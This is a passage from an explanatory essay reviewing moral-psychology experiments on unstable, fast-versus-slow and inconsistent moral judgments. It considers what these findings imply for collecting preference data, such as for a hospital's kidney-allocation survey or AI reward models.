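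If answers changed only because of noise, half of the people who switched answers between the first two surveys would switch back in the third. Suppose that someone's view stays the same and they have an 80% chance of picking A over B in each survey. The chance of answering A, B, A is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128, and the chance of B, A, B is 0.032, for a total of 0.16. The chance of switching and then keeping the new answer (A, B, B or B, A, A) is also 0.16. The two totals are equal whatever the person's chance of picking A.

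Few ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third surveys, so even with odds five times as high, only about a third of the earlier reversals would have been undone. This rough estimate ignores people who moved to the midpoint, and some participants may have repeated an answer they remembered. Still, it is consistent with some lasting changes of mind.

The other tests provide less evidence that people changed their answers through reasoning. When asked, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one case after thinking about it or discussing it. They accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two surveys, only slightly more than their share of the sample. Scores for open-minded and reflective thinking also did little to predict who changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often have poor insight into their own reasoning, so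 these tests aren't conclusive. Most of the changes were probably either noise or the effect of passing influences such as mood, and a minority were probably real changes of mind.

### Every way of handling unstable answers makes an assumption

Researchers who have only the choices must still decide what to do with someone like Maria. They could drop her answers, which assumes that they contain no useful judgment. They could average them, which would record her as undecided, though she may have been sure of her answers in both the first session and the last. Or they could keep only her latest answers, which assumes that she was learning rather than getting tired.

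AI researchers already make these choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were especially inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had rated one answer "much better". In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues keep the data but estimate how likely each recorded preference is to have flipped, and allow for that in training. Other methods that Keswani and colleagues discuss give extra weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people are learning but would amplify the effects of fatigue.

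Averaging works better for David's answers than for Maria's. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They object to inferring a weak preference when the person has none, or when the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

Dropping unstable answers would also remove the cases on which a hospital most needs guidance. Keswani and colleagues found that people disagreed with each other most on the same cases where they were least consistent with themselves. In the dilemma study, 54% of participants crossed the midpoint on at least one of the six cases between the first two surveys, so excluding everyone who reversed an answer would discard most of an attentive sample.

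### What asking for reasons would add

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. If Maria said she had misread the waiting times at first, or had come to care more about dependents, the hospital should use her later answers. If she said she was tired by the end, it should use her early ones. If David said the patients seemed equally deserving, the hospital could record a tie.

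Reasons could also reveal that an answer changed because the question left out relevant information, rather than because of noise or learning. In Keswani and colleagues' interview study, four of the 20 participants wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. Some people cared about dependents mainly if they were young. Such a person might imagine small children on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, and choose differently each time despite paying full attention and having the same values. Researchers could fix this by stating the children's ages and asking again.

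But asking for reasons can change the answer. Two interviewees changed their opinion about whether dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them to explain it. Their second opinion may well have been better considered, but they would not have given it unprompted. The hospital could measure this effect by asking a random half of its respondents for reasons and comparing their choices with those of the other half.

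## Experiments comparing quick and slow moral judgments

Asking for reasons also slows people down, and most lists of the conditions for a considered judgment include time to think. If slower verdicts are better, the hospital could ask everyone again and make them wait before answering, or keep only the slowest answers. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how thinking time affects moral verdicts, mostly using dilemmas about killing one person to save several.

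### What would make slow verdicts better

As with Rawls's sympathy test, nobody can tell whether slow thinking improves verdicts without already having a view about which verdicts are good. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) criticizes the common practice of avoiding this problem by assuming that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

Researchers can compare quick and slow moral judgments in four ways without assuming a moral theory. They can test whether slow judgments depend less on the wording and order of the cases, whether they are more stable when researchers ask again, and whether they differ less from person to person. They can also show people both their quick and slow judgments and see whether they prefer the slow one.

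Comparing how much wording and order affect quick and slow judgments is the most informative test, because hardly any respondent would say that the same facts deserve a different verdict when described differently. Greater stability or agreement is weaker evidence of better judgment, since prejudices can also be stable and shared. Asking people which verdict they endorse holds them to their own standards, but they may simply defend whatever they said last.

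Most of the experiments tested whether slow judgments favor one moral theory, because an influential account of moral judgment predicts that they will. These experiments made none of the comparisons described above.

### The dual-process account

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people judge moral cases using two kinds of thinking, which Rehren (2024) summarizes in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*. One is quick, effortless and unconscious, and tends to produce deontological verdicts, which are easiest to justify by rights and duties. The other is slow, effortful and conscious, and tends to produce consequentialist verdicts, which are easiest to justify by costs and benefits.

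Greene used this to explain why, in the two trolley cases that Singer discussed, most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. On his account, the thought of pushing the man sets off a strong reaction that slow thinking rarely overrides, while the thought of pulling a switch sets off a weak reaction or none.

This is a claim about how people think, not about which verdicts are right. Even so, some people, including Greene, were tempted to treat consequentialist verdicts as more reliable because of it. In arithmetic, the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, and slow thinking corrects it. If ethics works the same way, refusing to push is an uncorrected mistake. But we can't check that pushing is right the way anyone can check arithmetic.

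If slow thinking led people to favor consequences, giving extra weight to slow answers would help Patient B, who would gain more years of life. The hospital would then be favoring a moral theory, even though it weighted answers only by response time.

### Time limits and mental load

If Greene is right, people with little time or a busy mind should approve fewer sacrifices. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found this among 67 psychology students who judged ten dilemmas. One group had eight seconds to read and answer the question, while the other had to wait three minutes. In dilemmas where someone must manhandle an innocent person and use that person's death to save others, hurried students rejected the act 52% of the time and the others 31%. With another 80 students, Suter and Hertwig replaced the time limits with instructions to answer intuitively or to deliberate,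 and the rejection rates were 50% and 32%. Time made no reliable difference in the other dilemmas.

Rejection rates of 52% and 50% are about what random answers would produce. But the same hurried students rejected only 21% of the acts in another group of dilemmas, so they weren't answering at random throughout. The result for 34 students who spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively is harder to interpret. They rejected the act 31% of the time, just like those who had spent the three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought explains the lower rate, but the first reaction may also have faded. Either way, the time seems to have mattered more than any conscious reasoning.

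*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

| Proposed act | Approved under time pressure | Approved after a delay | Size of majority under pressure | Size of majority after a delay |
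|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a trolley onto a track with one person | 66% | 59% | 66% | 59% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 25% | 15% | 75% | 85% |
| Divert deadly fumes towards one patient | 59% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| Throw a dying person out of a lifeboat | 46% | 51% | 54% | 51% |

Across the four dilemmas, people approved 48.6% of the sacrifices under pressure and 45.3% after a delay, a difference that could be due to chance. On the footbridge, the case that best fits Greene's account, the difference was clear and the opposite of what he predicted. The last two columns show how much people agreed with each other, which can be compared without a moral theory. After a delay, people agreed more about the footbridge but somewhat less about the other three cases.

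Random clicking alone could explain the footbridge result, but it would not explain the rise in approval of the switch. If 29% of the hurried people had answered at random, approval in the footbridge case would have risen from 15% to 25%. The same random answers would have lowered approval of the switch from 59% to about 56%, but it rose to 66%.

A better objection is that 35 seconds may not have forced anyone to rely on intuition. When Tinghög and colleagues tested their method with a choice between two bowls of jellybeans, hurried people more often chose the bowl with worse odds, but that test had a seven-second limit. On the other hand, the 35 seconds included reading the dilemma, and Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 seconds just to read theirs. For slow readers, the limit may have tested comprehension more than intuition.

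Researchers can also give people a second mental task while they judge. Tinghög and colleagues had some of their 311 students remember seven-digit numbers. Those students approved 46% of the sacrifices and the others 51%, a difference in the direction Greene predicted but not statistically significant. In Greene's 2008 experiment with 82 people, a second task made consequentialist verdicts about three-quarters of a second slower but no less common.

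Rehren combined 68 studies of time limits, cognitive load, fatigue and prompts to reflect, with 14,003 participants. The pooled effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was only 0.06 standard deviations. On a question that splits people evenly, an effect of that size would change fewer than 3 verdicts in 100. Small studies that contradicted Greene's account seem to be missing from the published literature, and when Rehren accounted for their estimated results, the effect fell to −0.02. Restricting the analysis to the kind of dilemma Greene recommends for testing his account made little difference.

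The best remaining evidence for the account comes from studies that confirmed their method had worked, for example by checking that hurried people answered faster. In those studies, the effect was 0.11, or about 5 people in 100. An average near zero could also result from real effects in opposite directions that cancel out, and Rehren found that results varied a great deal, even within the same study. But a hospital could not use such effects to correct its data unless it knew their direction for decisions about kidneys, and these dilemmas are about killing, not allocating a scarce organ.

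### Puzzles, first answers and reasons

Researchers can try to change how people think instead of how long they have. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, using three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10.

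People who solved the puzzles first rated sacrifices as more acceptable than people who judged the dilemmas first, averaging 3.77 rather than 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was barely significant with 92 people, and the researchers had excluded 39% of their participants. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, reviews attempts to repeat the result. One with about 300 people found no significant difference, with averages of 3.19 and 2.99. Another found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Paxton's team did repeat the result with a different dilemma, but with only 17 people.

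Paxton and colleagues' second experiment is more useful here. They described consensual incest between adult siblings, which people tend to condemn even when they can't answer the arguments in its defense. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong, and some had extra time to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had the extra time. This suggests that reflection made people more responsive to the quality of an argument, which is a better sign that reflection improves judgment than a shift towards one moral theory would be. However, the experimenters had to decide which argument was the strong one, and a hospital that did the same could steer its respondents.

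Greene's account also implies that people who reach a consequentialist answer start with a different one and correct it. Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this in four studies in *The intuitive greater good*. Participants answered each dilemma twice, first under time pressure while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and then with no time limit. Most of those whose second answer was consequentialist had already given that answer the first time.

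Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, found that people who rejected the sacrifice were sensitive to the conflict between the two options even under cognitive load. Both considerations may therefore come to mind at once, and the verdict may depend on which is stronger for that person in that case. Some researchers would still keep part of Greene's account. According to *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

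Three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that reflection can make people respond more strongly to moral norms. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that the researchers gave 48 dilemmas to groups of 165, 249 and 503 people. The dilemmas varied in whether an act's benefits outweighed its harms, and in whether a moral norm forbade or required the act. This let the researchers estimate separately how much people responded to consequences, how much they responded to norms, and whether they generally preferred doing nothing.

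In all three experiments, people who had to think about reasons for their answers responded more to norms than people who had to rely on intuition. They were more sensitive to consequences in only one experiment. In the third experiment, some people had to think about their intuitions instead, and they showed no similar increase. Longer response times did not explain the effect either, so it seems to have depended more on what people thought about than on how long they thought.

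This is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow thinking favors consequences, but it does not show that norm-based verdicts are the corrected ones. The researchers did not control which reasons people considered, and a rule such as "do not lie" may come to mind simply because it is easy to put into words.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to inferring how people reasoned from the verdicts they gave. If half of the participants approve a sacrifice, half may have weighed the consequences and half followed a rule, but everyone could also have answered at random, or tried to weigh the consequences and made mistakes. Quinlan and Cohen argue that the method Ng and colleagues used has a similar weakness, because it treats an inconsistent answer as a failure to engage with norms or consequences and never as a mistake in applying them. The objection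 weakens claims about how people reasoned, but the shift in verdicts after people thought about reasons would still need an explanation.

### Whether reflection removes order and framing effects

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other people on pairs of moral cases. The order of the cases affected both groups about equally. People who read the footbridge case before the switch case, for instance, were more likely to judge the two alike. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because the arbitrary order of the cases can affect both the judgments and the principles, which will then seem to support each other.

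Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a follow-up, mentioned in the section on philosophical arguments, that gave reflection a better chance to help. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

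Besides judging trolley cases, every participant chose between two programs for dealing with a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. People usually prefer the certain program in the first version and the gamble in the second, although the facts are the same.

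Order and wording substantially affected philosophers' verdicts, at least as much as they affected the other group's. The instructions and delay did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they knew these problems, had expertise on them or had held a stable opinion before the study. This kind of reflection therefore did not improve the verdicts in the most informative of the four comparisons. However, the control group was not told to hurry, so some of its members may have reflected without prompting.

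In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to encourage reflection in five experiments with more than 1,800 people. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds, offered others double pay for the right answer, warned others that they would have to explain their answers, and gave others a math puzzle first. The cases were about knowledge and language, not morality. In one, participants judged whether a woman knows the time if she reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right.

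Of 18 comparisons with people who were not encouraged to reflect, only two showed any sign of a difference, and in both the extra reflection moved people away from the answer most philosophers accept. The experiments could have missed small effects. They also provide little direct evidence about moral questions such as those involving kidneys, because a person might have more to reconsider in a moral case than in one about a clock. But they suggest that researchers should not assume a delay or a bonus makes people's answers more considered.

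An effect that survives reflection may not be a mistake. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect?* (2026) examines people's tendency to say that someone knew about a side effect more readily when it was harmful than when it was helpful. Its three studies tried to reduce errors by showing people both cases together, giving them reflection puzzles and explaining the effect to them. The paper challenges the view that the tendency is an error. That interpretation is plausible where people might think the difference between the cases matters, but much less plausible for "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people die", which describe the same outcome.

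### Whether a short pause counts as reflection

Defenders of reflection can reply that a few seconds in front of a screen is not what Rawls meant by careful judgment. Kneer and colleagues discuss philosophers who demand even more. Antti Kauppinen, for example, thinks we can find out how people would judge on reflection only by talking with them, varying the example, drawing out implications and offering other interpretations, which none of these experiments did.

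The reply is partly right, since the failure of a 15-second pause is no evidence that an hour of discussion would also fail. But Kneer and colleagues point out that defenders must not define reflection so that any flawed judgment counts as unreflective, because then no experiment could count against them. Philosophers who specialize in these problems have presumably thought about them for far longer than 15 seconds, yet order and wording still influenced their judgments. A shift on a rating scale might leave a philosopher's settled view unchanged, but the disaster question required a choice between two programs.

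Critics also suspect that people use reflection to defend verdicts they have already reached. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that automatic emotional reactions produce most moral judgments and that people typically reason afterwards to justify them. Tinghög and colleagues note that people often struggle to explain their verdicts when asked, as Haidt's view would predict. His view also fits the finding that time pressure makes little difference overall. In a 2018 study, Matthew Stanley and colleagues found that reading reasons rarely led people to change a moral decision.

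If reasoning only justified earlier verdicts, however, a strong argument would persuade no better than a weak one, and thinking about reasons would not change verdicts. The incest experiment and the three experiments by Ng and colleagues count against both predictions. People in Stanley's study read the reasons after deciding, whereas Ng's participants thought about reasons before answering. If this difference in timing explains the different results, the hospital should ask people for reasons before they choose a patient. Because a changed verdict is not necessarily a better one, the hospital would still have to check whether asking for reasons first reduced the effect of the question's wording.

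### Response time as a filter

Surveys record response times automatically, but the time someone spends on a page includes reading as well as thinking. Suter and Hertwig separated the two by putting the question on its own screen. Their hurried students spent about 27 seconds reading a dilemma but less than three seconds answering. If a survey records only the total, a person who reads for 20 seconds and deliberates for 20 looks the same as one who reads for 35 and clicks after five. Keeping only the slow answers as considered judgments could therefore exclude fast readers who thought carefully and include slow readers who did not.

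Difficulty causes a less obvious problem. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* applies a formula from ability testing to five sets of moral judgments:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Here $a$ is a person's tendency to approve sacrifices and $d$ is how strongly the dilemma discourages approval. When the two are equal, the chance of approval is 50% and people take longest to answer. They are slow because the considerations are evenly balanced for them, whichever answer they give.

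Consequentialist answers can look more deliberate than they are because people who are close to undecided take longer to answer. Most people lean against pushing the man off the footbridge, so the few who approve are often close to undecided. Tinghög and colleagues describe research by Jonathan Baron and others which found that approving took longer than refusing in dilemmas like this one, but not in dilemmas that split people evenly. A later analysis of 26 experiments found that response time did not reliably predict people's verdicts.

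Filtering by response time can therefore change a result even if reflection changed nobody's answer. Suppose that 500 of the hospital's respondents find the choice easy, answer quickly, and choose A 80% of the time. Another 500 are torn, answer slowly, and split evenly. A has 65% of the votes overall but only 50% among the slow half. The hospital might conclude that A's lead disappears when people think longer, when the filter had only selected the people who found the choice hardest.

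Assigning the pause at random avoids this problem, because the people who wait will then be similar on average to those who don't. The hospital could also randomize the order of the patients and the wording of their descriptions. If order and wording influenced people less after a pause, that would be a reason to prefer the slower verdicts, whichever patient people chose.

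## Experiments in which people see their own conflicting verdicts

Researchers can show people two of their own verdicts that seem to conflict and ask them to judge again, instead of making them think longer. This form of re-elicitation is attractive for the hospital. Respondents change one answer because it clashes with another of their own, so nobody has to say in advance which of the two was wrong.

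### Consistency reasoning

In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar called this kind of thinking moral consistency reasoning. A person judges two cases differently, looks for a morally relevant difference between them, finds none, and revises one of the verdicts. Campbell and Kumar think people do this because they dislike treating like cases differently, and because it is hard to trust someone who does.

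Peter Singer's argument about famine is a good example. It works like this:

1. Most people think you must save a child who is drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins your new suit. Many of them also think you may spend money on luxuries when the same money could feed a starving child abroad.
2. They notice that the cases look alike. In both, a child will die unless someone helps, and helping costs little.
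3. They look for a difference that could justify the two verdicts, such as distance. Many people decide on reflection that distance alone doesn't matter, and the conflict starts to bother them.
4. They can now revise whichever verdict seems less secure, which Singer hopes will be the one about famine. Or they can suggest another difference, such as that only you can save the child in the pond, while many people could feed the starving one.
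5. They test the new suggestion by changing a case. Suppose other people are standing around the pond and doing nothing. If you must still rescue the child, the presence of other possible helpers doesn't remove the duty, and the two verdicts conflict again.

The main difference from reflective equilibrium is that nobody has to state a general principle at any step. This suits surveys, since most respondents can compare two cases more easily than they can formulate a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents Campbell and Kumar's account as one of the more optimistic responses to the evidence that arbitrary details sway moral verdicts. That optimism is justified only if ordinary people reason this way when given the chance.

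### How many people contradict themselves

In most experiments on wording, each participant reads only one version of a case, so the results cannot show how many people contradict themselves. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on the effect of describing an outcome positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in experiments where different people read the two versions. Averages like this are often too high, because small studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished.

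Suppose that 60% of one group approve a plan when they read how many people it will save, and 50% of another group approve it when they read how many will die. At least 10% of people must be reacting to the wording, but the figure could be as high as 90%, if 50% would approve only with the first wording and 40% only with the second.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against trusting some moral judgments. That conclusion applies to the verdicts people give before anyone points out a conflict, and people might still correct themselves afterwards.

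### A second look at matched cases

The best evidence comes from *Fallible but improvable*, a June 2026 conference paper. It reports two exploratory studies, with 148 and 451 people, followed by a main experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants answered on a six-point scale and gave the two cases different answers in 62% of the pairs.

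Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, as before. Another saw each pair on one screen, which psychologists call joint evaluation. A third group also judged the pairs side by side, but first saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent. The table shows what happened to the pairs that had first received conflicting answers.

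| | Separate screens | Side by side | Side by side after the prompt | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Reduced but not resolved | 18% | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| Worse | 7% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| Average fall in inconsistency score | 23% | 38% | 48% | 36% |

The inconsistency score in the last row adds up the gaps between a person's two answers across all five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25. Seeing the cases side by side reduced it by 15 percentage points more than seeing them separately, a small effect but very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt's additional 10-point reduction could have been due to chance, and the prompt did not raise the share of conflicts that people fully resolved.

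The 62% figure overstates how often people seriously contradicted themselves. A pair counted as inconsistent if the answers differed by even one point, and the average gap in those pairs was about 1.7 points. Some of these gaps are probably ordinary instability, since people often rate even the same case differently when asked again. In the repeated survey of sacrificial dilemmas, about half of the ratings changed by at least a point within a week.

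Instability cannot explain the improvement. Some gaps that arose by chance in the first round might disappear in the second and look like resolved conflicts, but chance would also open gaps in pairs that had matched, so the average score would stay about the same. Instead, it fell from 5.11 to 3.68 even among people who saw the cases separately both times.

A more serious worry is that participants guessed what the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Showing two nearly identical cases on one screen strongly hints that the answers should match. But if people were only responding to that hint, asking them directly about consistency should have made more of them give matching answers, and it didn't. This is some evidence against a pure demand effect, unless the side-by-side layout had already made the researchers' aim obvious.

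People who openly recognized their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, though some recognized it and kept their answers, and others reduced it without admitting it. *Fallible but improvable* concludes that researchers should not dismiss moral judgments as unreliable just because first answers are often flawed. That seems right, but consistency does not guarantee good judgment, since someone who gives equally prejudiced answers to two equivalent cases also gets an inconsistency score of zero.

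### One counterexample against a principle

A verdict can also conflict with a principle, as in reflective equilibrium. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested the principle that, when lives are at risk, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Most people strongly agree with this principle, yet they also think that a surgeon must not kill one patient for organs that would save five others.

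In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short cases. The last case was about the surgeon for some people and unrelated to morality for others. They then rated several statements, including the principle, on a slider with no numbers, which made it hard to remember their exact answers. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Among those 67, people who had read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

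In the second experiment, some participants first saw the principle six hours after the case. Among them, there was about a 67% chance that a randomly chosen person who hadn't read about the surgeon would agree with the principle more strongly than one who had, where 50% would mean no effect. This comparison included only 53 people, but it is useful evidence against a demand effect, because the researchers had surrounded the case with distracting ones and had not asked these participants about the principle while the surgeon was fresh in their minds.

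It is less clear that people changed their moral views. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". The surgeon case may simply have shown those people what the principle would permit. That would still be an improvement, much like learning what "in remission" means, but it would correct a misunderstanding rather than change a moral view. Also, nobody rated the principle before reading the cases, so Horne and colleagues infer the revision from the difference between groups.

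### Two dilemmas in one question

Joint evaluation can also force people to choose between the cases. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, used two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, the participant can flip a switch to drop a man through a trap door in front of a runaway boxcar, which kills him and saves five people. In the second, flipping the switch diverts the boxcar onto a side track, which kills one person and saves three. The trap door replaces the usual push, so neither act involves touching anyone.

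Some of the 300 participants judged only one version each. Among them, 41% would drop the man and 75.5% would divert the boxcar. The rest were told that both emergencies were happening at once and that they had time for only one switch. Of these, 45% chose to drop the man and 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar.

Much of this apparent reversal would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind. Someone who would flip either switch when asked about each separately has an obvious reason to choose the one that saves five when they can flip only one. If everybody who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar, then 41% would be willing to do either, 34.5% would only divert, and 24.5% would do nothing.

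| Choice when both happen at once | Expected if nobody changed their view | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar, saving three | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

About half of the people who distinguished between the two acts stopped doing so. Some decided that both were acceptable, but about three times as many decided that neither was. By the same calculation, support for diverting fell by a similar amount in a second experiment, with most of the movement again towards doing nothing. So seeing both cases together made people more consistent, but led them to opposite conclusions.

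Some of those who did nothing may have been avoiding a hard choice. When the researchers took away people's first choice and asked again, 19 of the 30 who had refused to act chose to drop the man, and 9 chose to divert the boxcar. In a third experiment, people who saw only one case rated dropping the man as less moral than diverting the boxcar (5.0 versus 6.0 on a ten-point scale), while people who compared the cases directly rated dropping him as slightly more moral. *Moral preference reversals* reports a similar reversal when the same people rated the acts both separately and together.

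This is a problem for the hospital because a forced choice between two patients is already a form of joint evaluation. People who rate one patient at a time might rank the patients differently. Comparison gives people information, since it is hard to judge whether 12 extra years of life is a lot without a reference point. But it also draws their attention to whatever is easiest to compare, which is often a number.

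### Help from other people

Campbell and Kumar illustrate consistency reasoning with a case from Norway under Nazi occupation. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at the door of a family who began to nurse him. The mother came to think they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found out. Then her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in hiding. She could not accept that the Oslo family should give Marius up, and she saw no relevant difference between him and Jan. Her family helped Jan escape capture.

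The mother did not notice the conflict until somebody else pointed it out. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that participants recognized inconsistency in someone else's judgments more often than in their own. They ran two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people, using samples representative of the UK population.

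The second experiment tested three explanations:

- People might defend their own verdicts. If so, having to account for their judgments should make them more honest, but it made no difference.
- People might put more effort into checking others. They did spend longer on it, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the gap.
- People might see conflict in others' answers because they don't know the reasoning behind them. They should then feel less confident about those assessments, and the results did not support this.

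The third explanation would be the most damaging, because it would mean that some of the inconsistencies people spotted were misunderstandings. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because confidence is only a rough measure of insight. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers advise asking other people to scrutinize our moral views.

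A hospital could follow that advice by having respondents review one another's answers. But a person who points out a conflict also creates pressure to remove it. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which Edward Royzman and colleagues interviewed four people whose answers on consensual incest between siblings were inconsistent. The interviewers pointed out the inconsistencies and advised each person to review their answers and revise them if appropriate. Two changed their verdict on the siblings, one changed her view of a general principle about breaking moral norms, and one changed nothing. McHugh and colleagues object that this procedure puts people under social pressure to appear consistent, so the three revisions may not show what those people really thought.

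A later test without the interviewer would help to distinguish revisions made under pressure from real changes of mind. Someone who revised a verdict under pressure will probably judge a new pair of the same kind inconsistently a week later, while a real change of mind should carry over. Neither the four interviews nor the second round of *Fallible but improvable* can settle which occurred, and the six-hour delay in Horne and colleagues' experiments is only a first step toward such a test.

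### Which verdict gives way

Consistency alone doesn't determine which verdict people should revise, even when they sincerely seek it. The Norwegian mother could have stuck to her original view and accepted that the family in Oslo should surrender her son. Singer's readers could decide that they have no duty to rescue the child in the pond. Most people find these conclusions repellent because they trust one verdict more than the other, and that trust doesn't come from the demand for consistency.

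In the surgeon case, people kept their verdict and gave less support to the principle. A committed utilitarian might instead keep the principle and accept that the surgeon should operate if nothing else were at stake. Either response would be consistent, so a hospital that collected only the final answers couldn't tell from consistency alone which was right.

People can also become consistent by adjusting their other views to fit the conclusion they are leaning towards. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, asked 251 people to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One advisor argued for the mine and another argued against it. Participants rated their agreement with 14 of the advisors' claims before they knew about the decision and again after they had made it.

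About half approved the mine. The two sides had started with similar views, but each side's ratings shifted towards the claims that supported its own decision. The same shift occurred in a second study with students, even when people rated the claims again before reporting any decision. It did not occur when people read about the same concerns without having to trade them off. Some of the claims were factual, such as those about how many jobs the mine would create, so some participants may have changed their minds about the facts to suit their verdict.

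People whose final beliefs fitted their decision better tended to be more confident. This is a problem for Rawls's test of certainty, which would count their verdicts as better evidence even though some of the certainty came from the adjustment. A hospital that wants to use consistency should at least settle the medical facts separately, by explaining them and checking that respondents still accept them after choosing.

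### The order of the cases

The order in which people read two cases can also determine which verdict they change. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) examines an asymmetry between the two best-known trolley cases. People who first read about pushing a man off a footbridge are then less willing to approve of diverting the trolley, but reading about diverting the trolley first does not make people more willing to push the man. If people only wanted to treat the cases alike, the order should affect both verdicts.

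Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute the difference to how each act leads to its results. Diverting the trolley saves the people on the main track and separately kills the person on the side track. If the trolley stopped just after the junction, the group would still be safe and nobody would die. People can therefore see the act mainly as a rescue or mainly as a killing. Pushing the man saves the others only by killing him, so people can't think about the rescue without thinking about the death. After considering the footbridge case, people see diverting the trolley as a killing too. Considering the trolley case first doesn't lead them to see the push as a rescue, because the footbridge case has no separate rescue to focus on.

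They compare this to how people see an ambiguous drawing. Most people see four prongs in it, unless they have just looked at a clear drawing with three. The switch case corresponds to the ambiguous drawing and the footbridge case to the clear one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of people in a survey approve of diverting the trolley if that case comes first, but only 50% do if it comes after the footbridge case. In either order, 20% approve of pushing the man, and all of them also approve of diverting the trolley. Then 50% of people judge the two cases differently in the first order, but only 30% do in the second. A researcher who chose the order that made respondents most consistent would put the footbridge case first, which would lower support for diverting the trolley by 20 percentage points.

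Randomizing the order prevents the researcher from choosing the result this way. But the 60% average would mix two groups that had reached different conclusions for an arbitrary reason. A better test would give everyone both cases, let them revise both verdicts, and then compare the final answers of people who started with different cases. If the two groups agree, the order no longer matters. If they still disagree, reconsideration has made each person more consistent without removing the influence of the order. Showing the cases side by side avoids a fixed sequence, although people still have to read one first.

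### Who decides that two cases are alike

All these experiments require the researcher to decide that two cases deserve the same verdict. This is easy when only the wording differs, for example when one version gives a 90% chance of survival and another gives a 10% chance of death. It is harder when the facts differ, because the researcher needs a view about which facts matter.

In the trolley cases, whether two verdicts conflict can depend on the moral theory used to assess them. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Someone who accepts this doctrine can consistently divert the boxcar but refuse to drop the man. A utilitarian researcher would record the same two answers as a contradiction and might ask the person to correct them.

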